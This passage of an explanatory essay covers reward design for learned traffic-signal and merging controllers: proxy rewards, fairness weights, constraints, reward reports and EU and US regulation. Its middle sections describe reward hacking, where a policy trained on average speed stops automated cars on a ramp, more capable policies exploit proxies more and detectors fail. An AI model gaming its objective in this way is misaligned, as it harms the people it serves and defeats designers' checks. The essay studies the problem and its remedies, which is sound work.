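A discount rate above about 0.93 would reverse the decision, so whether the driver ever gets a green light depends on a technical setting that few people outside the project would think to ask about.

Designers can also penalise long waits more heavily. In *DeCoR* (2026), which optimises street layouts together with their signals, the basic reward includes a penalty equal to the longest single wait multiplied by the total queue. For the stranded car, the penalty is 10 after ten seconds and 120 after two minutes, so releasing it eventually becomes the better choice. Another version of the reward adds a penalty that grows exponentially, to suppress extreme delays. A fixed maximum wait limits delays more reliably, since it applies whatever the policy has learned.

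Averages can also hide stranded cars from the people evaluating a controller. In *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control*, Mundane, Manoharan and Singh (2026) trained signals at one simulated junction with four different rewards.

| Reward | Average wait (s) | Average queue (cars) | Cars served | Average travel time (s) | CO₂ (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting time | 320.1 | 79.8 | 381 | 22.6 | 28.4 |
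| Queue length | 9.3 | 13.6 | 654 | 49.5 | 16.8 |
| Change in waiting time | 4.4 | 13.6 | 656 | 47.8 | 16.2 |
| Average speed | 16.7 | 13.0 | 664 | 41.9 | 14.3 |

The first signal had by far the shortest average travel time, although it served the fewest cars and had by far the longest queue. Cars that wait an average of 320 seconds can't finish their trips in an average of 23, so the two averages must cover different cars. The travel time probably includes only cars that got through. The reward was sensible here, since it penalised waiting, but the learning failed. The results were almost identical in all three training runs, perhaps because each run produced a policy that served one road and left the other waiting.

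### The cars that blocked the ramp

In the best-known study of traffic proxies, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt built four simulated tasks: controlling automated cars, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetic patient and playing an Atari game. For each task they wrote a "true" reward, representing what the designer wants, and one or more flawed proxies. They trained policies on the proxies and scored them on the true reward.

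The nine proxies had three kinds of flaw. Some gave a component of the true reward the wrong weight. Others replaced the goal with a related quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time. The rest measured the right quantity in too small an area. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways, for example, may push congestion onto local streets without noticing.

In the main traffic task, vehicles join a motorway from a ramp. Most of them follow a formula that represents human drivers. A small number are automated, and one policy sets the acceleration of all of these at once, so this was single-agent learning without self-play. The true reward combines commute time, smooth acceleration and safe gaps. The proxy reward replaces commute time with average speed.

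The policy learned to stop automated cars on the ramp, which blocked everyone behind them. To see why this raises the training score, suppose 40 cars are on the motorway and 10 are on the ramp, each with 1,200 metres to go.

| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp blocked for ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the 40 motorway cars | 12 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Speed of the 10 ramp cars | 12 m/s | 0 during the blockage |
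| Average speed | 12 m/s | 16 m/s |
| Average travel time | 100 s | 180 s |

A stopped car can lower the average speed only by its own share, no matter how long it waits, but its commute time keeps growing. Using average speed as the score therefore limits how much any one driver's delay can lower it.

Pan and colleagues also varied the policies' capability by changing network size, training length, action precision and observation noise. More capable policies often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward. Five of the nine proxies were misaligned in this way. With four of them, the true reward dropped suddenly once the policy passed a certain capability level. In the merging task, policies with small networks let the ramp traffic in and those with larger networks blocked it, so testing only the small networks would not have revealed the problem.

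The researchers tried to detect such policies by comparing their choices with those of a trusted policy, but no detector was reliable across all the tasks.

This is an early result from small simulations. The researchers designed the proxies to be imperfect, and the other drivers followed a formula, so no one on the ramp could honk or drive around the blockage. The result shows that an ordinary-looking traffic reward can fail badly and that a more capable learner can make the failure worse. Four of the nine flawed proxies did not cause this problem, and the simulations don't tell us how often carefully chosen rewards would.

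### Keeping a policy close to ordinary driving

Later researchers have used the same merging task to look for remedies. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from a definition. A reward is a proxy if it correlates with the true reward in the situations that some existing policy, called the base policy, usually meets. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to a lower true reward than the base policy achieves:

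J(π, R) < J(π_base, R)

Here J is the average return, R is the true reward, and π is the policy trained on the proxy. The definition needs a base policy because an earlier definition without one was too strict. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that the earlier definition counted a proxy as safe only if the proxy was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling.

Human drivers almost never stop on a ramp indefinitely. The correlation between average speed and commute time therefore holds in normal traffic and breaks down in the situation the policy creates. The remedy is to train the policy on

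J(π, R̃) − λ√χ²(μ_π ‖ μ_base)

where R̃ is the proxy and μ gives the share of time a policy spends in each combination of situation and action. The χ² term is small when the two policies spend their time alike and grows quickly when the new one spends time where the base policy rarely goes. If a policy spends 20 per cent of its time in situations that take up 0.1 per cent of ordinary driving, χ² is about 40. If it spends 0.2 per cent there, χ² is about 0.001. The constant λ sets how much this counts, and it should be larger when the proxy is less closely correlated with the goal.

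The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, in thousands.

| Policy | True reward |
|---|---|
| Formula for human driving (the base policy) | −2.28 |
| Trained on the proxy alone | −57.38 |
| Trained on the proxy, kept close to the base policy | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Training on the proxy alone did 25 times worse than leaving the cars to the driving formula. With the penalty, the policy achieved more than four-fifths of the improvement from training on the true reward. A simpler penalty on unusual actions, similar to the one Cornelisse and colleagues used to keep self-play close to human driving, scored −1.33.

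These figures flatter the remedy slightly, because the researchers chose the best λ by checking the true reward, which a real designer does not have. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point this out and choose their own settings without it. They train the policy against an imaginary opponent that picks the worst true reward still consistent with the assumed correlation:

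max over π of [ min over R of J(π, R) ]

On the traffic task and the others, their policies outperformed the earlier method's under the worst plausible reward and remained competitive on the actual one. They also found that the earlier method still let policies reach situations the base policy never did, partly because the network that estimates how unusual a situation is hadn't been trained enough. The designer still has to guess how closely the proxy and the goal are correlated.

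Both methods protect what the base policy already does well. But if a city used its current signal timings as the base policy, and those timings made pedestrians wait two minutes, a new policy with the same wait would incur no penalty.

### Writing a better reward

An alternative is to correct the reward, and designers of recent merging systems have added terms that discourage blocking. *Z-Merge* (2025) penalises cars that stop in the acceleration lane, more heavily the closer they are to its end. *Partial Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe Multi-Agent Control* (2026) averages speeds on the motorway and in the merging lane separately, gives each average its own weight, and adds a penalty for waiting.

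Separate averages help only if the weights are right. In the 50-car example, equal weights give 12 + 12 = 24 for merging and 20 + 0 = 20 for blocking, so merging scores higher. If the designer counts the motorway twice, the totals are 36 and 40, and blocking scores higher again unless the waiting penalty is large enough to offset the difference.

Ramp meters are signals that hold back traffic on a ramp and let cars onto the motorway a few at a time, so their designers have to decide how long a queue is acceptable. The reward in *Ramp Metering Control via Hybrid State Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has seven terms, including speed where the roads merge, with a weight of 1.5, and the length of the ramp queue, with a weight of −1. A further penalty with a weight of 20 begins when the queue fills 90 per cent of the ramp. The paper says that even this weight does not guarantee that the queue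 will stay off the street behind the ramp.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, 2026) tested whether a language model, Google's Gemini 3, could write the reward formula from a description of the goal in words. Using a traffic task from the 2022 study, they ranked 500 simulated runs by the model's reward and by the true one, then measured agreement on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When the goal was a high average speed, agreement was 0.94 with a realistic description and 1.00 with a very detailed one. When the goal was to balance speed against safe distances, agreement was 0.27 and 0.17 respectively.

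The researchers' own method infers the weights from preferences between pairs of imagined outcomes. It did better than direct prompting on most tasks, but when a language model supplied the preferences, it scored only −0.03 and 0.20 on the balanced traffic goal. The easy goal, average speed, was the one that had led cars to block the ramp.

### Pedestrians and crashes

Many reward functions for traffic signals leave out pedestrians because the simulated junction has none. Where researchers have measured pedestrians' waits, improvements for drivers sometimes lengthened them, as happened with meta-learning in the Lemgo tests.

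Including pedestrians in the reward can remove much of their delay. *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a policy to control a junction and nearby crosswalks together. At normal demand, pedestrians waited an average of 2.1 seconds, compared with 5.9 under fixed-time signals. The paper reports waits comparable to or shorter than those at crosswalks without signals, so the gain for pedestrians did not require long delays for drivers in this simulation. The policy switched the lights more than five times as often as the fixed-time plan. On a real street, minimum crossing times would limit how often the lights could switch.

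The same study shows why waiting time is a poor guide to safety. Pedestrians at crosswalks without signals also waited 2.1 seconds on average, so the two arrangements would score the same at normal demand under a reward for short pedestrian waits. But conflicts at the crosswalks without signals, in which a vehicle and a pedestrian both tried to use the crossing, rose from 1.8 at half the normal demand to 28.1 at two and a half times normal.

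Crashes rarely happen in SUMO, so many designers base safety rewards on near misses. *Z-Merge* penalises a car when its time to collision (the gap to the vehicle in front divided by the closing speed) falls below 1.2 seconds.

A car doing 20 m/s that is six metres behind one doing 14 m/s would hit it in one second, so it is penalised. If both cars are doing 20 m/s, the gap isn't closing and this penalty doesn't apply, although the driver behind would have only 0.3 seconds to react if the car in front braked hard. The reward in *Z-Merge* also penalises collisions, but that would discourage following so closely only if the simulated lead car sometimes braked hard.

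### Emissions

A signal that keeps traffic moving usually lowers emissions as well. In the comparison by Mundane and colleagues, the reward for average speed led to 12 per cent less CO₂ than the reward for the change in waiting time, although neither reward includes emissions. The average wait was longer, at 16.7 seconds instead of 4.4, but the average trip was six seconds shorter. Both the drop in emissions and the longer wait are uncertain because there were only three training runs, with large differences between them.

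Average speed gave good results as a proxy at a junction, although it had failed on the motorway ramp. A signal has fewer ways to exploit that proxy than a group of cars does, and this signal was also limited to 50 seconds of green at a time.

For mixed traffic, the researchers multiplied each vehicle's speed by its mass, because a heavy vehicle uses more fuel to get moving again. A bus counts as much as eight cars, which happens to favour its passengers, but a lorry counts as more than five cars and a motorcycle as about an eighth of one. Total CO₂ was slightly lower than with the change-in-waiting reward, but the difference was far smaller than the variation between runs. A person-based reward, such as the one in *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, would rank the same vehicles very differently.

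### Delay moved to other streets

Total travel time can fall while one group of people loses time. Suppose a new timing plan saves 10 seconds for each of 6,000 drivers on a main road and adds 40 seconds for each of 1,000 residents who join it from one neighbourhood. The total falls by 20,000 seconds, so the policy earns a higher reward. If the same neighbourhood loses every time the system retrains, its residents could bear most of the added delay. Most of the learned signals described earlier were evaluated by averages over all cars, which cannot show whether one group is losing time.

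Minnesota's ramp meters involved no learning, but they created a milder form of the conflict in the 2022 study. In 2000, after complaints about long waits, the legislature had the state switch off about 430 meters around Minneapolis and St Paul for several weeks. The motorways carried about 9 per cent less traffic, and crashes rose by 26 per cent. The meters had therefore done a lot of good overall, but they had made drivers on the ramps wait. When the state switched them back on, it limited the wait at local ramps to four minutes.

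A designer can build fairness into the reward by giving more weight to long waits or to the worst-off area. Either choice usually raises the total delay somewhat. In the example above, protecting the 1,000 residents by rejecting the new plan makes the total delay 20,000 seconds higher than it would be under that plan, or about three seconds per person.

### Traffic that faster roads attract

People drive more when roads are faster. They travel further, make trips they would otherwise have skipped, or stop taking the bus. The economists Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found in 2011 that driving in American cities rose roughly in proportion to the length of interstate lanes. Better signals would probably have a smaller effect than new lanes, but they also encourage driving when they make trips quicker.

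In a 1996 British review, Phil Goodwin estimated that a 10 per cent cut in travel time raises traffic by about 5 per cent at first and by up to 10 per cent in the long run. Suppose new signals cut travel time by 10 per cent and emissions per trip by 6 per cent. Total emissions would fall by only 1.3 per cent if the number of trips grew by 5 per cent, and would rise by 3.4 per cent if it grew by 10 per cent. This calculation ignores congestion from the extra cars, which would slow everyone down and discourage some of the new trips. It also leaves out the benefit of the extra trips to the people who make them.

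The omission of extra trips is harder to fix than the others. A designer can add a term to the score for pedestrians or CO₂, but no term can represent extra trips if the simulator sends out the same number of cars whatever the signals do. Braess's paradox can occur with a fixed number of drivers, as long as they choose their own routes, but many training simulations leave out route choice too.

### Whether conventional signals are any better

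Defenders of learned control can fairly reply that conventional signals have the same faults. Engineers have long calculated fixed plans to reduce vehicle delay, often with little regard for pedestrians. Max-pressure counts vehicles, so it would give the green light to the 20 cars rather than the bus if the roads ahead were clear. Without a limit on waiting, it could also leave the car on the side street waiting indefinitely, because a busy main road would almost always have the higher pressure. The existing plan in Atlanta favoured one direction along the avenue, without a stated formula that drivers going the other way could cite.

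On this view, an explicit reward is an improvement because people can read it. If pedestrians have a weight of zero, a councillor can ask why. Engineers can then change the weight, retrain the policy and report how much the change delays drivers. Old timings can be unfair for reasons nobody remembers, and improving them can have little effect on traffic. Transport for London reported in 2022 that it had reprogrammed some crossings to show green to pedestrians until a vehicle approached, with virtually no effect on traffic.

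If the city publishes the formula, the reply holds for what a reward leaves out, but it is weaker on what the reward will lead to. Readers would not guess from the phrase "average speed" that cars will block a ramp. In the Tartu simulation, the penalty for crossing a red line looked reasonable until Sisask and colleagues watched cars drive round the end of the line. Readers of the ramp-metering formula can see that one penalty has a weight of 20, but they would have to run the policy to find out how long anyone waits.

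Stronger optimisation also removes protections that nobody wrote down. A fixed plan serves every approach in every cycle, so a driver on a side street gets a green within a minute or two even if the engineer never thought about that street. A pedestrian may get a decent crossing time because the main road has more green than it needs. A learner that can choose any phase next will give those seconds to the main road if its reward counts only cars. Designs that keep the phases in a fixed order, like Taoyuan's, preserve some of these protections but give the policy fewer ways to respond to traffic.

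The results of Pan and colleagues also suggest that good behaviour may not last through an upgrade. If a city retrains its signals with a larger network, better sensors or a longer run, the reward stays the same but the new policy can find strategies that the old one missed. Engineers would need to repeat their tests for pedestrians, side streets and buses each time, even if the headline score had improved. Fixed limits, such as a maximum wait or the mask on Interstate 24 that prevents large drops in the speed limit, still apply however capable the policy becomes, provided the detectors and controllers that enforce them work.

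## Who sets the objective and how it can be checked

When a reward has terms for different people's delay, the weights on those terms determine how much each person's time counts. If a signal's reward counts a minute of a driver's delay and a minute of a pedestrian's equally, the signal will make ten pedestrians wait a minute to save eleven drivers a minute each. Whether that is fair is a policy decision, but the engineers who write the reward often make it, because training can't start until the weights are set.

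Suppose the reward has three terms:

r = −(w_c C + w_b B + w_p P)

C, B and P are the minutes that people in cars, people on buses and pedestrians lose at a junction in an hour, and each w is a weight. The engineers compare two timing plans.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes lost by people in cars | 300 | 380 |
| Minutes lost by people on buses | 100 | 95 |
| Minutes lost by pedestrians | 150 | 90 |
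| Reward with all weights at 1 | −550 | −565 |
| Reward with the pedestrian weight at 2 | −700 | −655 |

Plan A scores better with equal weights, and plan B scores better once a pedestrian's minute counts for more than 1.25 times as much as a driver's. *EvoSignal* (2026), which uses a language model to evolve signal-control programs without reinforcement learning, reports a case where the weights also determined which program scored higher. It scores programs on travel time, queue length and waiting time. At one simulated junction, a program designed with more weight on travel time and queues cut travel time from 277.7 to 271.9 seconds and the queue from 163 to 156 vehicles, but waiting time rose by 22 per cent, from 34.3 to 42.0 seconds.

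The weights in that score are also hard to interpret because its terms have different units. Without rescaling, equal weights would make one car fewer in the queue count the same as one second less of waiting, a trade-off nobody would have chosen deliberately. Engineers often adjust the weights until the results look reasonable, and *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* (2026) notes that weighted sums can need extensive tuning of this kind. Engineers who do this are still deciding whose time matters more, but they leave no record of why.

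### A choice of policies

Engineers can instead train a range of policies and let elected officials choose among them. The useful policies lie on the trade-off curve, or Pareto front, where no goal can improve without another getting worse. Plans A and B could both be on it, since A is better for drivers and B is better for everyone else.

One way to produce the range is to give the policy the weights in its objective as an input, as Gigaflow does for simulated drivers. *Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Runtime-Tunable Transit Signal Priority* (2026) does this for the balance between buses and other vehicles, so a city could change the priority without retraining. The paper tested 11 settings at three junctions, from no weight on buses to all the weight on buses, and found a smooth range of trade-offs. It also reports the average delay for the worst-delayed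 tenth of other vehicles, which would reveal a setting that helps buses by severely delaying a few other vehicles.

A city can also use the curve to compare controllers before anyone has agreed on the weights. *C-MP* (2024), which describes a non-learning form of max-pressure control, plots travel time along a main road against total travel time. In heavy traffic, every point on the combined curve came from the C-MP method, so it offered the best available trade-off whichever goal mattered more.

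Some points on a trade-off curve are unacceptable. *Pareto Conditioned Networks* (2022) trained policies for a simulated crossing between a two-lane and a one-lane road, with the number of cars served and their waiting time as the two goals. The policy at one end of the curve never changes the lights, so cars on the smaller road never get through. It still counts mathematically as an efficient trade-off, so a person has to rule it out.

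The number of possible weightings also grows quickly with the number of goals. If the weights add up to 1 and are set in steps of 0.1, three goals give 66 combinations and five give 1,001, far more than a council could examine. Training a separate policy for each would take a great deal of computing.

Varying the weights can also miss reasonable compromises. Suppose drivers wait an average of 10 seconds and pedestrians 40 under one policy, both wait 28 under a second, and drivers wait 40 and pedestrians 10 under a third. With equal weights, the even policy averages 28 seconds and the other two average 25. With any other weights, one of the lopsided policies does even better, so the even one is never chosen. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (2020) states the general rule that a weighted sum finds only points on the outer hull of the curve. A city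 could alternate the two lopsided policies so that each group waits 25 seconds on average, but under either policy one group would wait 40 seconds.

### Fixed limits

A limit such as "nobody waits more than 90 seconds" is easier to debate than a weight of 1.25. In constrained learning, the program maximises the ordinary reward while keeping some cost below a limit:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

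J_R is the policy's average return, J_C is the cost, such as the average pedestrian wait, and d is the limit. A common method turns the limit into a weight that the program adjusts itself:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)) after each round

The policy learns to raise L. If pedestrians wait 55 seconds on average and the limit is 40, a step size η of 0.01 raises the penalty weight λ by 0.15, so the next round penalises their waiting more. Once the average wait falls below 40 seconds, λ shrinks. The final λ is roughly how much the return would rise if the city relaxed the limit by one second. For example, if λ settles at 3, the return would rise by about 3.

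In 2019, researchers at OpenAI tested this method on simulated robots that had to reach targets while avoiding hazards. The method kept hazard contact close to the limit, and the robots earned less reward than robots trained without a limit. The result is encouraging, but it comes from simulated robots, not traffic.

A limit on an average protects groups better than individuals. If 90 pedestrians wait 20 seconds and 10 wait 220 seconds, the average wait is 40 seconds, which meets a 40-second limit. The limit also applies only to simulated traffic, so the policy may exceed it on the street. A fixed rule in the signal controller, like the action mask near Nashville, avoids both problems.

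Some limits on waiting time are impossible to meet. Suppose a junction has four phases with traffic waiting for each, and each needs 20 seconds of green and five seconds to change. A driver who just misses a green then waits 80 seconds, so no policy can guarantee a maximum wait of 60 seconds. If that limit were set, λ would keep rising in training until the limit outweighed almost everything else in the objective. Engineers therefore have to tell the council which limits the junction can meet before the council votes on one.

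### Weights from residents

A city can also ask people what the weights should be. Residents compare pairs of outcomes, such as plans A and B, and a program finds the weights that best explain their answers. A common model gives the probability that someone prefers B as

P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(R_A − R_B))

where R is the reward that the estimated weights give each plan. If B's reward is higher by 1, the model expects 73 per cent of answers to favour B. The program adjusts the weights until these predictions fit the answers as closely as possible.

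Transport economists have long used surveys of this kind. The US Department of Transportation's guidance on cost–benefit analysis values personal time spent walking or waiting about twice as highly as time spent in a vehicle. With that weight for pedestrians, plan B is better. But the figure is a national one for comparing investments, and people at a particular crossing, such as one outside a school, may value that time differently.

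People who use a service can also choose its weights directly. In a project published in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues asked donors, volunteers, recipients and staff of a food charity in Pittsburgh to compare possible deliveries. They built a model of each person's preferences and combined the models' votes to decide where each delivery should go. The researchers reported a fairer distribution of food, and participants felt that the models represented their views. Only a small group took part, and a delivery is easier to judge than a signal policy that slightly affects thousands of people.

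Residents will disagree, and the way a city combines their answers can determine which plan it chooses. Suppose 60 per cent think a pedestrian's minute should count as one driver's minute, and 40 per cent think it should count as two. The city would choose plan A if it used the median weight, which is 1, and plan B if it used the mean, which is 1.4. The choice of respondents matters too, because a survey of car owners would miss many of the people who cross on foot.

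*Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control* proposes using feedback from an AI model instead of tuning weights by hand. This would save engineers' time, but the feedback doesn't measure what a city's residents want, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues got poor results when they used such feedback for a balanced traffic goal. None of the traffic controllers described so far uses weights based on a survey of residents.

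### Reward reports and outside checks

Whichever method a city uses, people need to be able to find out what objective it chose. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by Thomas Krendl Gilbert and co-authors, proposes a document called a reward report, which records what a system optimises, why its designers chose that goal, what behaviour they expect and how they will check it. The designers update the report whenever the system or its behaviour changes. One of the paper's examples is a hypothetical traffic controller.

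A reward report for a traffic signal could list a pedestrian weight of 2 and an expected longest wait of 60 seconds. If measurements in June then found waits of 95 seconds, the next version would have to explain the difference, which a published formula alone would not reveal. A companion paper, *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), describes the reports as a way to connect reward functions with the resulting behaviour, and names trade regulators among the intended readers. Its long-term goal is certification, with the reports forming part of a standard approval procedure. Until a regulator requires them, a company can leave out unfavourable measurements.

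Operators also need a way to override the policy. Nobody can review decisions made every 0.6 seconds, as they are in Salford, so the override is mainly a switch that returns the junction to its old program. The switch works only if the old program's timings are still reasonable and somebody is on duty to notice the problem. Operators may never use it on an unfair policy, because a side street where drivers wait two minutes looks normal on a control-room screen.

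Staged testing can catch some faults before they affect anyone. A city can run the policy in a second simulator, connect it to real signal hardware, and then feed it live data without letting it control the lights, as the Nashville team did with its signs. The policy can then run for limited hours before it takes over fully. The city should write down in advance what would end each stage, such as a pedestrian wait above 90 seconds, because a team that has spent two years on a project will be tempted to explain away a bad result.

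Running the system on live data without letting it control traffic can't show how drivers will respond to it, so it still needs to be evaluated after launch and after each retraining. The evaluator should have no stake in the result and should be free to publish it. A legislature can order such a test itself, as Minnesota's did with the ramp-meter shutdown.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of road traffic, so a learned traffic signal controller may count as high-risk. High-risk systems are legal, but they must meet requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy.

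These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including road traffic. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that this date is fixed, whether or not technical standards are ready. Companies that follow official European standards are presumed to comply, but only one such standard had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline.

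A system already in service on 2 December 2027 must meet the requirements only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities, which run most traffic signals, must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. It is unclear whether retraining a policy with a larger network would count as a significant change.

It is harder to say whether a program that times signals to reduce delay is a safety component. Under the amended Act, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The new Article 6(1a) excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation and service efficiency. But Article 6(1b) still includes any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, so a company can't avoid the category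 just by describing its product as an efficiency tool.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) exclude systems that only optimise performance, and an analytics platform that doesn't directly change how traffic is managed. But their high-risk examples include a system that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights accordingly. They warn that a malfunction in a related system that communicates with road users could cause gridlock, obstruct ambulances or make crashes more likely at busy junctions.

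If these rules applied to the systems described earlier, Google's Green Light would probably fall outside the category because engineers decide whether to adopt its recommendations. The Nashville speed-limit policy would probably be included, since its purpose is to prevent rear-end crashes. VivaCity's signals would be harder to classify. The draft tells regulators to consider whether a backup system would prevent the harm, and the company could argue that a failure would cause delay rather than crashes because a separate controller enforces the safety rules. A regulator could reply that delay can also be harmful, for example when an ambulance is stuck in a queue, and that the controller doesn't prevent it.

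The category is also narrower than the examples suggest, because under the draft a traffic system is high-risk only if its user is a road authority or operator that a member state has identified as critical under a separate directive. Two cities could therefore run the same program under different rules. Supervision by an operator would not by itself take the program out of the category.

The European Commission describes its guidelines as non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft dates from May 2026, before the Omnibus became law, so it does not settle how Articles 6(1a) and 6(1b) fit together. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

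Even classifying the system as high-risk would do little to constrain the weights in its objective. The category concerns physical harm, so a signal that makes pedestrians wait two minutes without endangering them could meet every requirement. As adopted in 2024, the Act also exempts critical infrastructure, including road traffic, from two duties that would have helped. Public bodies need not assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, and people affected by its decisions have no right under the Act to an explanation.

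### United States rules on traffic control devices

US federal rules mainly cover what a signal shows drivers and pedestrians, regardless of which program times it. Federal regulation 23 CFR 655.603 makes the *Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices* the national standard for signs, signals and markings on all roads open to public travel. The Federal Highway Administration published the current edition, the eleventh, in December 2023. States had until 18 January 2026 to adopt it or bring their own manuals into substantial conformance with it.

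The manual's standards are mandatory, but engineers may depart from its guidance if they have good reason. The guidance is that a yellow light should last three to six seconds and that pedestrians should have time to cross at 3.5 feet per second. A pedestrian who steps off the kerb as the walk signal ends therefore needs 16 seconds to cross a road 56 feet wide. A learned policy has to allow for these times.

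An agency needs the Federal Highway Administration's permission to experiment with a device or use that the manual does not allow. The agency must include a plan for evaluating the results in its request and agree to stop if the experiment proves unsafe. A learned policy that shows ordinary lights in an ordinary way would probably not need this permission, however unusual its timings.

23 CFR Part 940 also requires a systems engineering analysis for traffic-technology projects paid for from the federal Highway Trust Fund. The analysis must compare alternative designs and identify the resources needed to run the system. A city could use it to compare a learned controller with a recalibrated conventional one. Neither regulation sets how much a minute of a pedestrian's time counts relative to a minute of a driver's, so the state or city that runs the signal decides.
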